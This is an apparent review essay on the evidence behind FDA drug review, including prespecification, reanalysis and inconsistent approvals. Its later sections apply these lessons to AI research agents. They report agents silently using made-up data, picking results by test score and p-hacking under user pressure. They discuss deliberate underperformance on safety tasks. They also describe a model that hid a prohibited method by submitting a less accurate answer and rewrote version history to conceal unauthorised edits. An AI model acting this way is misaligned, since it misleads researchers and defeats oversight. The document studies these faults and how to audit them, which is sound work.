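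Some articles also gave a different result from the one in FDA's files. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every fluoxetine trial in FDA's files had been published, yet the drug's effect was 10% smaller in the files than in the articles. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in one article, which combined them, used a method other than the primary one to handle dropouts, and led with a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the primary results FDA had reported for the two trials, they got an effect of 0.10 (p = 0.27).

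FDA approved all 16 drugs, so the failed trials changed the estimated benefit without preventing approval. The study covers one class of drug, and the newest approvals in it date from 2013. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared, partly because FDA tends to approve the doses that did well. The study is good evidence for the value of seeing every trial and holding it to its planned endpoint. It can't measure what FDA gains by rerunning an analysis, because Turner and colleagues compared FDA's results with journal articles, not with the analyses sponsors had submitted to the agency.

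### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence for prespecification comes from outside drug regulation. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier investigators had registered their trials before publication, but all the later ones had, and registration required them to declare their primary endpoint publicly.

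Other results from the later trials support the obvious explanation. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If the investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary endpoint, they might have claimed success in as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost exactly the earlier rate of 57%.

But the switch to registration coincides perfectly with the change of period, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin considered several alternatives:

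- Later trials might have compared treatments with effective drugs instead of placebo, but about 60% of trials used placebo in both periods.
- Drug companies might have become less involved, but they had a part in 23 of the 25 later trials.
- The supply of good new drugs might have dried up, but nearly all the treatments had been studied before.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.

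The institute was also more involved in designing the later trials, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

Their list of trials suggests two more doubts. The first is about endpoints. About half the earlier trials had a surrogate as the primary endpoint, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones, and surrogates are usually easier to improve. But this explains little of the decline, because the share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The second doubt, about timing, is stronger. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration could have stopped those investigators from switching endpoints once they had results, but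 it can't have influenced their original choice.

The antidepressant figures support the same conclusion. The share of failed trials that journals reported as failures rose from 11% to 47% over a period in which journals, and then Congress, began to require registration. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. Prespecification probably accounts for a good part of both changes, but neither study shows how much.

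### Reanalysis from patient records

Estimates of how often a reanalysis changes the conclusion range from never to about a third of the time. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) found 37 published reanalyses, of which 13 (35%) led to a different conclusion about who should receive the treatment. In nine of the 13, the new conclusion was that more patients should receive it. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent authors. Researchers have little reason to publish a reanalysis that agrees with the original, so 35% is almost certainly too high for a typical trial.

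Two groups avoided this problem by choosing the trials first. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, requested data for 37 trials from two journals that require authors to share it. They received usable data for 17 and fully reproduced 14. Of the other three, two contained errors that did not affect the conclusion, and one described its methods too poorly to check.

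Naudet and colleagues repeated each analysis exactly as the article described it, which tests little beyond the arithmetic. HOPE-3 would have passed such a check, because FDA reproduced Capricor's p-value before rejecting the choices behind it.

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*. They drew a random sample of 62 main studies behind European approvals from 2017 to 2019 and obtained data for ten. Their analyst worked from the data and the protocol, without seeing the sponsor's report or analysis plan, and the conclusions held in all ten. But sponsors are less likely to share data if they expect a re-analysis to contradict their results. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%.

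Together, the two groups obtained usable data for 27 trials and overturned no conclusions. Miscalculation therefore seems rare in trials whose investigators are willing to share their data, and a reviewer who only reruns the sponsor's code should expect to find little. Review is probably more useful when it tests the sponsor's choices, but neither study was designed to measure that benefit.

Patient records can also reveal fraud. The anaesthetist John Carlisle screened more than 500 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and judged that 14% contained false data, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that the figure was 44% among trials where he could examine individual patients' data. Repeated or impossible values are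 much easier to spot in a list of patients than in a table of averages. Editors may also ask for records mainly when something looks wrong, which would account for part of the gap.

Jiang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Improving Clinical Decisions Through Primary Trial Data Review*, compared FDA's assessments of three cancer drugs with the journal articles on the same trials. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, summarises what FDA had found:

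- Olaparib may have led to worse outcomes in men with advanced prostate cancer who lacked a BRCA mutation. The article gave no sign of this, and FDA restricted approval to men with the mutation.
- In the trial of sotorasib, where everyone knew who was getting the drug, investigators' readings of scans favoured the drug, and the sponsor had some scans reread in a way that altered interim results. The articles had reported only the uneven early dropout.
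- On ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy, more patients died early in treatment, a risk the articles did not make clear.

These findings involve much more than arithmetic. But the authors chose three drugs that had gone before an advisory committee, which FDA convenes for perhaps one new drug in ten or twenty, so the comparison gives examples of what a review can catch but doesn't measure how often reviews catch such problems.

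### What the power to refuse adds

The three cancer drugs also show that a reviewer's finding has a direct effect only if the agency acts on it. FDA changed who could receive olaparib because of its concerns about the drug, but left sotorasib's accelerated approval in place despite having concerns about that drug too.

FDA's power to refuse an application matters even when FDA doesn't use it, because sponsors hand over their data to get a decision, while outsiders have to ask for it. Naudet and colleagues asked after the papers were published and got usable data for 46% of their trials. Siebert and colleagues got data for 16% of theirs, after a median wait of 253 days. An earlier audit they cite found data available for 9 of 61 industry trials in leading medical journals.

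A legal duty is weaker when nobody enforces it. According to Turner and colleagues, sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in uncollected fines under the American law on reporting trial results.

Sponsors also report bad news selectively when they can. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases about them. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for refusal given in the letters.

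All this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares similar agencies with and without the power to refuse. A fair test would be hard to arrange. Still, the evidence suggests that the three advantages are harder to separate than they look, because FDA's power to refuse gives it a reliable supply of plans and data.

### Inconsistent decisions

MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the files for all 174 novel drugs that FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one recorded disagreement among FDA reviewers in 42 of them (24%). Most disagreements concerned details such as warnings or follow-up studies, but in 12 files the staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug. FDA attached a follow-up study or a risk-management plan to 11 of those 12 approvals.

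Statisticians took part in only 12 of the 155 individual disagreements. Four of those 12 were about approval, and statisticians opposed it in three, even though under FDA's template they should make no recommendation. MacGregor and colleagues could count only recorded disagreements about drugs that FDA approved.

Disagreement between specialists isn't necessarily a failing, because there would be little point in having several who always agreed. It is more worrying when FDA reaches different decisions on the same evidence. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes a study of this problem by Perrine Janiaud and colleagues, who worked with FDA statisticians and received most of their funding from FDA. They identified 22 drugs that FDA first refused because of doubts about effectiveness and then approved between 2013 and 2018. For 15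 of the drugs, the sponsor resolved the doubts with additional material, such as a new trial, a corrected data set or a new subgroup analysis. For the other seven, the sponsor supplied no new information.

For those seven drugs, either the refusal or the approval was probably a mistake, though the study can't show which. Janiaud and colleagues found that some decisions changed when a different division of FDA took over the application. In two cases, FDA moved towards approval after the sponsor reminded it of its past decisions. No decision memo cited the reasoning behind any other approval. Janiaud and colleagues compare this unfavourably with courts, which have to deal with precedent, and propose a searchable database of past decisions.

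These were close calls, and the authors say most approvals are not. The study also leaves out drugs that FDA refused and never approved, so seven out of 22 is not the rate at which FDA changes its mind. But a consistent standard is most useful in borderline cases, because almost any competent reviewer would reach the same answer on the easy ones.

### The cost of delay and of refusing drugs that work

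A demanding review harms patients when it delays a drug that works. Carvedilol was approved a year after its first committee vote. In the American trials, about 78 in every 1,000 placebo patients died. If carvedilol prevents 35% of such deaths, as the later trial in sicker patients suggests, then going without it for as long as those trials lasted would have led to about 27 extra deaths per 1,000 similar patients.

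Vesnarinone, which caused about 40 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in its larger trial, shows the danger of the opposite error, approving a harmful drug. Doctors can count deaths among people taking a drug, but nobody can name the patients whom a refused drug would have saved.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that the balance between approving useless drugs and refusing good ones should depend on the disease. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each error, then looked for the trial design that minimised the expected total harm. The best one-sided significance threshold was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and just over 1% for prostate cancer. By their estimates, the FDA's usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient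 for prostate cancer.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Expected harm is lowest if the agency approves a drug whenever the trial's result is at least R times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one, where

R = (harm of approving a useless drug × probability that the drug is useless) ÷ (harm of refusing a working drug × probability that it works)

Suppose half the candidate drugs work, and each trial is large enough to detect a working drug 90% of the time at the usual significance threshold of 2.5%. The best threshold then depends only on how harmful it is to approve a drug that doesn't work compared with rejecting one that does.

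| Which mistake is worse | Best threshold (useless drugs that pass) | Working drugs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a working drug, 20 times | 24% | 0.5% |
| Refusing a working drug, 5 times | 13% | 1.7% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Approving a useless drug, 3 times | 2.5% | 10% |
| Approving a useless drug, 5 times | 1.7% | 13% |

Under these assumptions, FDA's usual threshold is therefore right if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as refusing a working one, but few people would accept that ratio for pancreatic cancer drugs.

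The weak point in this calculation is the probability that a drug works, which nobody knows well for a new kind of treatment. If only one candidate in five works, R is four times as large, and 2.5% becomes the right threshold even when refusing a working drug is a third worse than approving a useless one.

The share of useless candidates would also change if FDA relaxed the threshold. At 24%, a company testing useless drugs could expect about one success in every four trials. At $19 million a trial, the lower of the estimates given earlier, each success would cost about $80 million, compared with $760 million at 2.5%. Some companies would find that a good investment, so the share of useless candidates would rise and FDA would have to tighten the threshold again. This is a reason not to go as far as 25%, though it doesn't refute the case for varying the threshold.

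FDA already varies its standard of evidence, mostly by judgement and often after seeing the results. Agreeing on a looser threshold beforehand is a better way to be flexible, because neither FDA nor the sponsor yet knows which threshold would favour the drug. FDA's draft guidance allows this for some diseases.

### FDA in late 2026

This work needs experienced staff, and FDA is short of them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported on 12 November that FDA was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions after mass departures in 2025, and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. The article doesn't give a separate figure for statisticians. Some analysts cited by Gardner expect FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

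Outsiders also have not been able to count on seeing FDA's reasons for refusing a drug. The agency gives them in complete response letters, which it traditionally kept confidential. This is one reason most studies of its decisions cover only approved drugs. Under Makary it began publishing the letters promptly. It paused in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed publication days later. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported signs of another pause (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

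According to Hobbs, FDA had posted its November letters to Capricor and Summit Therapeutics by 2 December. FDA had refused Summit's lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, because the drug had at first failed to extend survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). Summit stressed in its announcement that no approved treatment for these patients had met that standard either. Investors and doctors can now compare the company's account with the letter.

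FDA may not keep publishing the letters, because the legal status of the practice is unsettled and the work is laborious. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner who favoured publication, said after leaving the agency that the obstacle had been a shortage of people to remove confidential material from the letters, not industry's objections.

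## Selective reporting and hidden failures in research done by AI agents

FDA reviewers look for faults that sponsors have committed before, but AI research agents might not commit the same ones. For instance, an agent owns no shares in the company, but its user may hope for a particular answer, and its developer may have trained it to produce work that scores well.

A research report can mislead through error, selection or concealment, and a reviewer needs different evidence to find each of them:

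- An error is a mistake in the method, the code or the reasoning. It can push a result in either direction, and a reviewer can find it by redoing the analysis properly.
- Selection means choosing what to report after seeing the results. Every number in the report may be correct, so a reviewer needs a list of everything the agent tried.
- Concealment means leaving out or misstating something that readers need in order to judge the result. To find it, a reviewer needs a record that the agent could not edit.

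In the drug cases, Capricor's impossible confidence interval was an error, whereas InterMune selected the patients with milder lung disease and concealed the timing of that choice. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an analyst's ability to find the right method and the ability to resist pressure towards a particular answer.

None of these definitions depends on intent. An agent that swaps in a different data set without reporting it has misled the reader, whatever its reasons.

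### Wrong tests and silent errors

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents choose statistical tests, using 425 tasks built from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics course materials. Each task gives the agent a data set and a scientific question but does not name a method. The agent picks a test, runs it, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. A program then compares these with a reference analysis that experts have checked.

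GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached the right conclusion on 93% of the easy tasks and 58% of the hard ones, which need a more specialised statistical model or contain deliberately damaged data. Tossing a coin would give 50%. GPT-5.4 both reached the right conclusion and reported a p-value close to the reference on only 31% of the hard tasks. The standard for "close" is fairly generous. If the reference is 0.01, anything from about 0.002 to 0.04 counts.

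In one task, the agent had to test whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample. A few extreme points dominated the data. GPT-5.4 noticed them but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association. The code ran correctly and the report was fluent, but a rank-based test found no association.

Miao and colleagues also trained their own model, Fisher-R1, on simulated data sets with known answers. The larger version reached the right conclusion on 66% of the hard tasks, slightly better than GPT-5.4. The researchers attributed 78 of the smaller version's 213 failures to a wrong model or study design, 65 to mishandled data problems, and none to arithmetic alone. Naudet, Siebert and their colleagues also found few calculation mistakes in their reanalyses of human trials.

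These scores probably understate the agents' ability, because an analysis that differs from the reference can still be defensible. But each task has only one hypothesis, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents correct for multiplicity.

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared chatbots with agents that run their own code. The agents eliminated almost all the "loud" failures, where a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the "silent" ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent. An agent can act on the error message from a crash, but it gets no such message when a script returns a wrong value.

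A random error is as likely to hurt a claim as to help it. But if an agent makes many attempts and keeps the best, any errors in the result it keeps are more likely to help the claim. For example, a bug that leaks test answers into the training data might raise accuracy by ten points. That version would beat every valid attempt, so the agent would keep it.

### The best of a hundred equal versions

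Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a method on a test of 1,000 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 50%. Luck moves each score a little above or below 50%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0158

or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the best version scores about 54%. The agent seems to have gained four points, although no version is better than any other.

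The scores would be independent if each version answered its own 1,000 questions. Normally all versions answer the same questions, and similar versions tend to get the same ones right. If any two versions are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Luck that all versions share doesn't affect their ranking, and the remaining luck is √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, times as large as it would be if the scores were independent. The table gives the average number of points by which the best version's score exceeds its true accuracy.

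| Versions tried | Independent scores | Versions agree on 75% of questions | Versions agree on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Testing all the methods on the same questions makes the false gain smaller but no less likely to look significant. Suppose the agent compares its best version with an equally good older method. The standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.2 points if their scores are independent, and falls to 1.0 point if all the methods agree on 90% of the questions. The best version's lead shrinks in the same proportion, so in both cases the best of 100 versions has about a 40% chance of looking significantly better than the older method at the one-sided threshold of 0.025.

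Choosing the version with the highest score can also miss a real improvement. If one of the 100 versions were truly two points better than the rest and the scores were independent, it would rank first only about one time in eight.

The 100 versions need not look like separate experiments. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher who uses a language model to label data can adjust the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format until the desired result appears.

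### What two AI scientist systems did

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can plan a project, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper without help. It looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and picking results by their test scores.

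Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers wrote the rules and the data, they knew how difficult each data set was and what score an honest method could reach.

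In the benchmark test, each system had to choose four of 20 data sets listed under coded names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order was random. A system choosing at random would pick those four about once in 4,845 attempts. This is careless, but it doesn't favour any particular result.

The AI Scientist v2 chose data sets fairly evenly across difficulty levels until Luo and colleagues told it the best previous score on each one. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%. The reason for the shift isn't clear. High previous scores are hard to beat, so an agent trying to make its results look good might do better to avoid those data sets. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so they could not have been selecting on results.

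To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system trained on them in 20 runs each, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its runs. Luo and colleagues found that such scores arose because the system had used only part of the data set they supplied or had made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs.

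Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned neither substitution, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left them out too. In a drug trial, reporting results from invented patients would be fraud. The explanation in one of Agent Laboratory's logs was that a synthetic data set would make training or prototyping faster. That sounds more like a shortcut than a plan to deceive, but the paper's readers are misled either way.

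To test whether the systems would report whichever measure made them look better, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted the test set so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly followed the order of the measures in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system had picked the more flattering measure.

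The clearest case of selection was in the part of each system that chooses which experiment to develop or report. Good practice is to choose between methods using separate validation data and to use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on every score, and asked each system to choose one per project. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

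| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best on validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Chose the best on validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst on validation, original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| Chose the worst on validation, reversed test scores | 10% | 49% |

Both systems therefore use test scores to choose between candidates, and The AI Scientist v2 relies on them heavily. The reversal is artificial, since validation and test scores normally agree, so it can't show how much choosing by test score inflates results in an ordinary project. With only five candidates, the inflation would be small. On Luo and colleagues' test set of 10,000 items, the best of five equally good methods would gain about 0.6 points by luck if their scores were independent. An agent that tried 100 methods on 1,000 items would gain almost seven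 times as much.

These systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now well out of date. Some of the carelessness, such as taking the first four items on a list, has probably become less common. But the use of test scores to choose experiments comes from how the developers built the systems. A better model won't correct it if the program still shows the model the test scores and prompts it to pick the best experiment.

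### Telling an agent what to find

Luo and colleagues did not tell the systems which answer they wanted, but users often do. Asher and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, would "p-hack", or try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They ran 640 sessions on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and applied increasing levels of pressure to produce a significant result.

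According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), two AI agents refused when the user asked outright for a significant result. They called the request scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When the user presented the search for a significant result as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents worked systematically through alternative analyses and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more choices open.

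The request that worked resembles a request for a sensitivity analysis, and an agent that refused to run one would be useless. The agent should report the whole range of results rather than only the favourable end, and refusing requests because of how they sound doesn't distinguish between the two.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same data that 73 teams of human researchers had already used to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Most of the human teams did not conclude that it does. Alizadeh and colleagues ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under neutral instructions. They then ran both again, telling them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

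| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average share of estimates significantly in its favour | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed even though its estimates barely changed. This could happen because it produced so many estimates. A neutral run contained 53 on average, about ten of them statistically significant in favour of the hypothesis, so it always had a supporting result to cite. Codex averaged 18 estimates, and its conclusions mostly did not reverse.

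This also helps reconcile the study with Asher and colleagues' result. Picking the most favourable estimate from a list inflates the headline figure without changing the list. A reviewer who examined only the full set of estimates, or only the conclusion, would have missed the problem in Claude Code's runs.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule is the part of the agent's plan that sets in advance what would count as support, for example significant effects on at least four of six outcomes. Of Claude Code's plans, 11 of 20 had such a rule under neutral instructions and 8 of 20 had one under the instruction to confirm.

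But their own figures suggest that a written rule gave little protection. Of the 20 runs told to confirm the hypothesis, 18 supported it. Only 12 of the 20 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have supported the hypothesis, whereas none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Some of the later rules were easier to satisfy, and the agent often ignored the rules it had written. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted the plan's rule, down from 10. Like a drug sponsor whose work nobody checks, an agent that knows the desired answer can write a plan that favors it, or depart from the plan if it doesn't.

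Both agents' average estimates hardly changed when the instructions only stated that the agent was a researcher who believed immigration strongly reduces support. Claude Code backed the hypothesis in 5 of these runs and Codex in 4. Human teams with anti-immigration views had produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams. This suggests that a stated belief affects the agents' estimates less than a real one affects people's, though the evidence comes from one data set and one question.

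Pressure can also make a model reject a true finding. Balani and Panda gave a model written summaries of four sets of made-up results and collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and instruction. When asked to make the strongest case that the results mattered, the model almost never claimed an effect that wasn't there. With the smallest study, it instead mistook an inconclusive result for good evidence of no effect. But when told to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under neutral instructions.

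The thirty responses were all to the same summary, so they are closer to one case than to thirty independent ones, and another language model scored them. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who plans to tell an AI reviewer to look hard for faults.

### Poor work that looks like a negative result

Selective reporting usually makes a result look better than it is. An agent can also mislead by doing poor work and presenting it as its best effort. Suppose a developer gives an agent two large sets of equally difficult coding tasks, and describes one as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. If the agent completed 30% of the capability tasks but only 20% of the safety tasks, it would probably be holding back on the safety tasks.

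An agent that objects to a task can refuse it openly, so the researcher knows the work hasn't been done. If it does the work half-heartedly instead, the researcher gets no such warning.

The problem would be very hard to detect for a reviewer who saw only the safety tasks, because a score of 20% could mean that the tasks were hard. If an agent tests a safety method half-heartedly and reports that it doesn't work, researchers may drop a good idea. This damage is easy to overlook, because people tend to check surprising successes more carefully than failures. Drug regulators face a similar problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where sloppy work makes the two drugs look alike.

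Some models have hidden how they got an answer. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a newsletter from the group behind Asher and colleagues' study, describes examples Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos Preview model. In one internal test, the model came across the answer to a question by a prohibited method. It noted in its reasoning that its submission should not be too accurate, then submitted a less accurate answer. In another, it edited files without permission and rewrote the project's version history to hide the changes.

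### What an auditor can find with the run record

Luo and colleagues also measured how much it helps an auditor to see the logs and code behind a paper. For each of their four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The auditor, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) given written rules on what to look for, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

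| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 49% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Picking by test score | 53.5% | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% | 78% | 30% |

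The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. A stronger model would probably gain more from the logs and code, but no auditor can recover omitted information from the paper alone.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low to rely on. Half the projects in the experiment were faulty. If only 10 in every 100 were faulty, the auditor would flag about 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound projects, so roughly three-quarters of the projects it flagged would be sound. Luo and colleagues also had to insert some of the faults by hand, including every case of leaked test data, because the systems had not produced them often enough. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

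Alizadeh and colleagues also asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published figures from the original immigration study. With the original code, both agents matched every figure except one that the study had misprinted. With the published methods and results but no code, Codex matched 39% exactly and Claude Code under 1%. The study had not mentioned several decisions about the data, such as how to treat people who did not report their income. Agents working from the methods alone still got the direction and significance right about 70% to 80% of the time, which suggests that a reviewer without code can check the broad conclusion but can seldom tell why a figure differs.

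The run record helps only if it is complete and the agent can't change it. A model that can rewrite a version history can remove its failed experiments from it, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not catch misconduct that isn't recorded in the logs. Publishing the record might deter some misconduct as well as expose it. Free Systems described an experiment to test whether agents p-hack less when they are told that reviewers will read their reasoning, but had not yet reported a result.

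## Applying the review steps to an AI research claim

Suppose a reviewer has the complete run record of an agent that claims a change to a model's training reduces deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a real search for such changes in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents retrain small language models to reduce ten faults, including deception, which they define as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false.

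For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent wrote up a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour and received a score on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues used more safeguards than most researchers do, so their study is useful for showing what a reviewer would still need to check.

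### Sorting exploratory results from confirmatory ones

An exploratory run searches for an effect, while a confirmatory run tests one stated claim under a fixed plan. The agents in this study tried roughly 150 methods per fault and used the scores to decide what to try next, so those runs were exploratory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. From the leading methods, they picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, a system that holds conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. They treated only Petri as the final test because they had already used the hidden benchmark to choose the method.

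A reviewer can classify any result by asking what the agent had seen when it chose what to run. If it had seen scores on the same test questions, the result is exploratory. "Exploratory" is also the safer label in doubtful cases, because testing an AI model again usually takes few resources.

Treating search results as findings is a much worse mistake. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search other models for patterns of behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. With existing search methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Madras and colleagues then spent half the queries on searching and half on testing the candidates afresh, and corrected for multiple testing. The false share fell to around their 10% target, but the same number of queries produced 36% fewer true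 discoveries.

A common sign of trouble is a claim that fits the results too closely. If the agent set out to reduce deception and now reports less deception "in long role-play conversations", the reviewer should check when role-play was added to the plan.

### Sealing the plan

A drug trial takes years, so a plan dated before the results is good evidence that nobody chose the analysis to fit those results. An AI agent can run an experiment in an hour, look at the results and then write the plan, so the plan's date is weaker evidence. The plan therefore has to specify in advance everything the agent could tune, and someone other than the agent should hold the test data.

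*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template in which the researcher records the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for retries and refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. To show why this detail matters, Vaccaro tested language models in 2,430 different ways for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Someone could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

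For the deception claim, the plan has to settle at least six things.

**The metric.** A single benchmark is easy to interpret but easy to game. Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so large gains on some benchmarks can't make up for no gain on another. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

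The test questions can be visible to the agent, hidden from it, or written after it has sealed its plan. Writing new questions takes the most work but gives the best protection. Reading the agent's code is a poor substitute for testing on new questions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers predicted that one agent's solution would not transfer to new data, but its core algorithm transferred best.

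Chen and colleagues compared each method with the untrained model. A stricter baseline, similar to a placebo, would be the same model after the same amount of training on neutral text. Without it, readers could mistake an effect that any further training would have produced for an effect of the method.

**The number of seeds.** A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, so runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. Suppose the old and new training methods both yield models that lie 40% of the time on average, but the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The agent trains one model with each method and asks each model 1,000 questions. If its test accounts only for chance variation from the questions, it will wrongly find a significant improvement about 18% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. To have an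 80% chance of detecting a true five-point fall in the lying rate, it would need eight or nine training runs per method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents often present a single seed as representative.

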